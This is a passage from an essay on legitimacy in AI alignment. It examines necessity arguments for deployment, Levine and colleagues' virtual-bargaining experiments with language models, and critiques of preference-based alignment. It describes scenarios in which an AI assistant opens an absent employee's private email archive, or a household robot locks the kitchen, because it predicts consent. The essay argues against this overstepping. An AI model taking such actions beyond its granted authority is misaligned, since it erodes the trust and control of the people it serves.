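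The danger must usually be imminent, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that may be years away. Defenders can reasonably reply that the last chance to prevent a harm sometimes comes long before the harm itself. Someone who has swallowed a slow poison, for example, may need the antidote today even if the poison would take a month to kill them. But this reply relies on forecasts that the catastrophe will come and that nobody will be able to stop it later, and the coalition's own modellers would make both.

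Emergency measures must also be proportionate. Suppose two policies would each bring the yearly chance of catastrophe below one in a thousand, one by inspecting large data centres and the other by monitoring everyone's computer. Necessity supports only the inspections, even if monitoring has other benefits that would make it more attractive in a bargain. The solver could help find the least burdensome measure that would suffice, but it would then be minimising burdens rather than maximising joint gains. As in the tug case, necessity doesn't justify giving the rescuer a larger share.

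The greatest difficulty with justifying deployment by necessity is how long the deployment would last. Necessity could justify a first stage of weeks or months while people prepared to vote, but not a policy lasting decades. Egypt declared a state of emergency after President Anwar Sadat was assassinated in 1981, and it lasted until 2012. The people who benefit from emergency powers often decide whether the emergency is over, so they have a reason to keep finding new dangers. Fixed time limits prevent this only if someone else decides whether to extend them. Holding people accountable after thirty years of an AI deployment would also mean little, because many of those responsible would have retired or died.

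### Simulated agreement as a guide for AI systems

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems decide how to behave by approximating what rational, fully informed people would agree to. Because real negotiations are slow and even simulated ones take computing power, a system would choose among several ways of doing this. It could bring people together to negotiate, simulate the negotiation (which the paper calls virtual bargaining), or follow a rule that summarises earlier bargains.

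They see many everyday rules as easy-to-use approximations of an ideal agreement. For example, a sign might reserve a road for emergency vehicles. Its wording suggests turning away a car carrying medical staff and letting through an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend, but drivers would probably agree to the opposite in both cases. Following the sign literally is easy and usually right. Imagining what drivers would agree to takes longer but handles the exceptions.

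In the paper's mathematical version, the ideal agreement maximises the product of everyone's gains, called the Nash product. The system should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the computing power the method uses. Suppose virtual bargaining would achieve a product of 24 with a penalty of 6, and a rule would achieve 20 with a penalty of 1. The system should then use the rule, which scores 19 to bargaining's 18. But tripling one person's utilities, which leaves the Nash solution unchanged, raises the products to 72 and 60, so bargaining now scores higher, at 66 to 59. Designers would therefore have to decide how much computing power a unit of each person's gain is worth.

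Levine and colleagues tested the idea on the language models DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They developed their prompts on 130 stories about a man called Hank, whose neighbour is away and can't be reached. In one, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in the neighbour's garden with a plastic one. In another, the stranger offers Hank ten cents to pour concrete down the drains.

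The main test used 240 stories about AI agents. In the 120 hard ones, breaking a rule would do little harm and benefit everyone. For example, a project assistant could save a launch by opening one work email in the private archive of Chloe, an employee who can't be reached. Success would bring the team, including Chloe, $1.2 million in bonuses and two years of job security. In the 120 easy stories, breaking the rule would do more harm and bring a small benefit only to whoever broke it. The researchers gave the models four kinds of instruction.

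| Instruction to the model | Accuracy on hard stories | Length of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no, without guidance | Reasonable, but notably lower than on easy ones | Shortest |
| Apply the most obvious rules | Low | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| First choose between rules and negotiation | Between the two | Between the two |

All four approaches were nearly perfect on the easy stories, so letting the model choose its method saved computing power on ordinary cases. This also kept much of the accuracy on unusual cases. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most.

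However, Levine and colleagues decided the correct answers themselves, by working out what would benefit everyone. The right answer was to break the rule in every hard story and keep it in every easy one. The negotiation prompt also told the models to seek mutual benefit and ignore their earlier assumptions about rights. The high scores show that the models could reason this way when told to, but not that real people would accept the results. A model could also have scored just as well by checking whether the benefit was large and the harm small.

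The experiment gives even less support to the claim that rules approximate ideal agreements. Rules worked on the easy stories because the researchers wrote those stories so that rules and bargaining would lead to the same answer. Some real rules come from something like a bargain, but powerful people imposed others. Rules also let people make plans. Chloe may keep personal messages in her archive because she trusts that nobody will open it. If an assistant may open the archive whenever it predicts that she would agree, she can no longer rely on that. The prompt left out this problem by telling the models to assume that their answer might set no precedent.

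### The critique of preferences

Two of the paper's contributors, Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin, had earlier helped write *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the view that an aligned AI should satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible. It argues that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to them but should not themselves be the target. For example, if most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, that does not show whether they think such copying is acceptable. *Beyond Preferences* suggests that copyright holders might have a veto, and mentions Scanlon's theory as one possible justification.

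They also reject the idea of a single powerful AI that maximises humanity's combined preferences, because the calculation would be intractable, developers would have no incentive to build such an impartial system, and the attempt would concentrate power in a way likely to favour its creators. They prefer many systems, each following standards that the people concerned have negotiated for its role. Dalrymple's solver avoids part of this criticism, because it works within safety limits and doesn't simply add up utilities. But it still selects one policy for everybody based on their preferences. The later work on virtual bargaining also measures mutual benefit by preferences or welfare, although Levine and colleagues note that Scanlon's test could replace these measures.

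Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, are more hopeful about combining people's judgements. They expect careful methods to produce fairer systems, more accurate feedback and broader public support. But they also give an example in which 23 voters rank three options and the winner depends on the method. C wins under a points system, A wins if the least popular option is eliminated first, and B wins under a method based on pairwise majorities. Even a perfect forecast of all 23 ballots would not determine the winner until somebody chose a method.

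Later papers mostly extend the critique. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that preferences don't capture why people hold them or what they mean socially, and lists contractualist models among the better alternatives. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for training language models on human preferences treat those preferences as uniform and unchanging, even when the designers aim for pluralism. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues for a non-negotiable floor that would rule out many preferences people have, while leaving room for different values above it. A floor would protect people from a bad bargain, but those whose preferences it excluded could fairly ask who set it.

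*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI system that would protect people's ability to pursue many different goals, without estimating what they want. A person who can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has one bit of power, and a person who can choose among four has two bits. When the system adds up everyone's power, no gain to a person who already has a choice between two outcomes can offset taking away someone else's last such choice. This would guard against some of the worst deployments without relying on uncertain predictions of people's wishes. But the system would still use its own model to work out which options people had, and having many options under a system does not mean that a person has agreed to it.

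### Considerate acts and power over others

Predicting what people would agree to is often a good way to be considerate. A household robot might reasonably put off vacuuming because it expects everyone would want the baby to sleep. If the parents disagree, they can tell it to start. Suppose the robot instead locks the kitchen at night because it calculates that the family would agree to a diet. The prediction may be just as accurate, but the parents now need the robot's permission to eat. The family let the robot into their home to clean. Predicting their wishes can help it do that job well, but it can't give the robot new authority over them.

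Simulated agreement might still help justify what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls the liberty to rule, which creates no duty to obey. For example, it could help show that a policy was proportionate or that nobody had a reasonable complaint.

The researchers who favour simulated agreement partly recognise this limit. Zhi-Xuan and her co-authors accept norms that people would hypothetically agree to, because real negotiation can't cover every case. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also calls for standards that are legitimate as well as fair where AI systems exercise power over others. Levine and colleagues consider real bargaining especially important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement. A worldwide AI deployment fits that description far better than deciding whether to open Chloe's email does.
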